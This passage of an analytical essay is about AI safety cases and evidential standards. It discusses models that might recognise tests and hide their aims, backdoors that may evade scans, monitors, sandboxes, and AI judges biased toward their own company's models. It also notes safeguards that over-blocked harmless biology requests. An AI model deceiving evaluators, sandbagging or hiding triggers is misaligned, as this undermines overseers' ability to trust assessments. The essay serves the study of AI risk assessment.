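The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as acting without being noticed. Tests can support this, but only if the models showed what they can do. The third is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it:

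1. Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
2. Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
3. The particular processes that produced these models are somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
4. The company's assessment of the models' alignment makes it unlikely.

None of these alone supports the conclusion "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how they combine. Suppose the odds of severe misalignment start at 1 to 4, and two pieces of evidence are each five times as likely without severe misalignment as with it. If they are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 100. If the first result guarantees the second, the odds fall only to 1 to 20.

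The first and fourth claims could easily fail together. A model that recognises tests and hides its aims might pass an alignment assessment, and earlier models might have done the same. Anthropic says one limitation of the argument is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The fifth claim is partly about whether monitoring, code review and sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model) would prevent a catastrophe. Researchers can test a monitor on simulated attacks, and parts of a sandbox are simple enough to verify formally. The seventh claim, that the company has considered the right threats, depends on expert judgement. The eighth, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, can't rest on scanning alone, because a capable attacker may be able to hide a backdoor from any feasible scan. Proof could therefore strengthen a few steps, but the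 overall conclusion rests on testing and heuristic judgement.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret ambiguous results in its favour. She thinks safety engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 supports her criticism. The aircraft already had a safety case when a fire on board led to the deaths of all 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the fleet had flown for decades, so the document did little to uncover the danger.

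Defenders of safety cases reply that the method includes a search for faults. Bloomfield and Rushby encourage reviewers to challenge each step and to develop arguments for the opposite conclusion. This reply largely accepts Leveson's criticism. The search works only if reviewers have the time, access and incentive to find faults, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to stop looking early.

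AI reviewers don't fully solve this problem. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and Claude may notice mistakes that the human authors missed. But Claude could share the faults of the models under review. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, especially models from the judge's own company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

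### How the cost of error changes the standard

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements when deciding whether to accept a hypothesis. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. He thought people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

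Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. In 2000 Heather Douglas pointed out that scientists make similar choices much earlier in their research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, for example, pathologists had to decide whether borderline changes in rats' livers counted as tumours. Counting them makes a false alarm more likely but a missed danger less likely. An AI developer faces the same trade-off when deciding how suspicious a reply must look before a judge counts it as a lie.

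An auditor's decision can change with the cost of error, even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose a company is considering a model from an outside supplier, and 1 in 100 such models contains a trigger. The company's scanner catches 95% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Rejecting the model would cost $5,000. If a trigger goes unnoticed, the loss would be $1 million if the model sorts incoming mail and $100 million if it approves payments. The table shows the expected loss from using the model.

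| Evidence | Probability of a trigger | Expected loss: sorting mail | Expected loss: approving payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One clean scan | 1 in 1,960 | $510 | $51,000 |
| Clean results from two scanners, misses correlated at 0.5 | 1 in 3,700 | $270 | $27,000 |
| Clean results from two independent scanners | 1 in 38,800 | $26 | $2,600 |

Without a scan, the company should reject the model for either use. One clean scan justifies using it to sort mail, because $510 is less than $5,000, but not to approve payments. A second scanner of the same quality would justify the payment system only if its misses were close to independent of the first scanner's. (The table assumes that false alarms are independent.)

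The base rate is a guess, and changing it can also change the answer. If one model in ten had a trigger, the expected loss from using the model to sort mail after one clean scan would be about $5,600, slightly more than the cost of rejecting the model.

False alarms also matter, and developers sometimes make a safeguard less sensitive to reduce them. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced safeguards that sent risky requests to a less capable model. The company had tuned them conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the company had cut the blocks on biology by about 85%, though it still barred work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve both medicine and weapons.

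Such requests are hard to classify by subject alone. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked all questions about isolating toxins would also block questions from scientists doing this kind of research.

### What regulators accept

Aviation regulators set the required evidence according to how severe a failure would be. Testing alone can't demonstrate the failure rates required of an airliner's most critical systems, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also looks at how developers build a machine-learning component. In the second issue of its concept paper on the subject, from March 2024, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and check that the component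 performs well on new data and stays stable when inputs change slightly. Proofs of robustness can help show stability, but developers still need other evidence that the data match the conditions of real flights. EASA proposed more formal guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

Regulators of medical devices rely more on measured error rates. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its trial enrolled 900 patients whose images had not been used to train it. The system detected 87.2% of cases that needed a specialist and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients. Both figures exceeded the targets the researchers had set in advance, 85% and 82.5%.

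Missing about one case in eight would be unacceptable in many settings, but it is easier to accept here because the disease usually develops slowly, patients with a negative result should be tested again within a year, and many people with diabetes otherwise get no regular eye examination. The trial could measure the error rates because specialists could establish the right answer for each patient. The agency's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices also asks developers to test on data separate from the training data and to report results for relevant groups of patients, since good average results might otherwise hide a high error rate in one group.

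The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, sets no comparable error rate. Signing it is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models that could pose very large-scale risks. Developers identify and analyse these risks, define levels of risk and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A template by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on that chapter and includes sections on risk acceptance, comparison with similarly safe models, and estimates of when a model might reach a higher level of risk.

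The code's flexibility lets a company set much of the standard that its own model must meet. That flexibility is understandable, because nobody has a collection of general-purpose models with known catastrophic risks on which to measure sensitivity. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on these models, which gives regulators more scope to challenge the standards companies set.

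### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. For the higher threshold, Anthropic asks in its system card for the earlier Mythos 5.1 whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop and deploy a novel weapon. The lower threshold concerns known weapons, and Anthropic had already decided to treat recent models as having reached it.

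In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The evidence on Mythos 5.1 was also mixed. Two chemistry experts compared its help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four. In an exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease, graders couldn't reliably tell general biologists' plans from specialists' plans when both groups had the model's help. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model was below the threshold, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would notice.

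For Mythos 5.2, the company again had people work on difficult problems with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the model's system card. In a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. In a scenario on rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that people working without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

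Other results suggested that the model was below the threshold. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited studies that were only loosely relevant and exaggerated the originality of small changes to existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable of helping with literature reviews and computational analysis but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details mattered. It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold.

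The low feasibility scores are the strongest evidence for that decision, because a model that could replace a world-leading specialist should have helped at least some teams score higher. But the tests might have missed such an ability. Teams reported problems with the software around the model, which may have lowered their scores, and a well-resourced team developing a weapon would have far more than 16 hours. The estimates of time saved are also opinions, and people may misjudge what they could have done without help.

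Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on AI releases, agreed with the decision and thought a modest improvement was unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold. But he complained that Anthropic had not said clearly what result would have changed its conclusion. He also doubted that the same method would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance, because someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses on which the company's conclusion depends. If that happened after release, the model could become more dangerous when used by skilled people, even with the same weights, and a test that was accurate in November would no longer show what people could do with it.

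Access restrictions make a mistaken decision less harmful. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The general public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. These restrictions partly protect the company if it has underestimated the model, provided that the safeguards and vetting work and nobody steals the weights.
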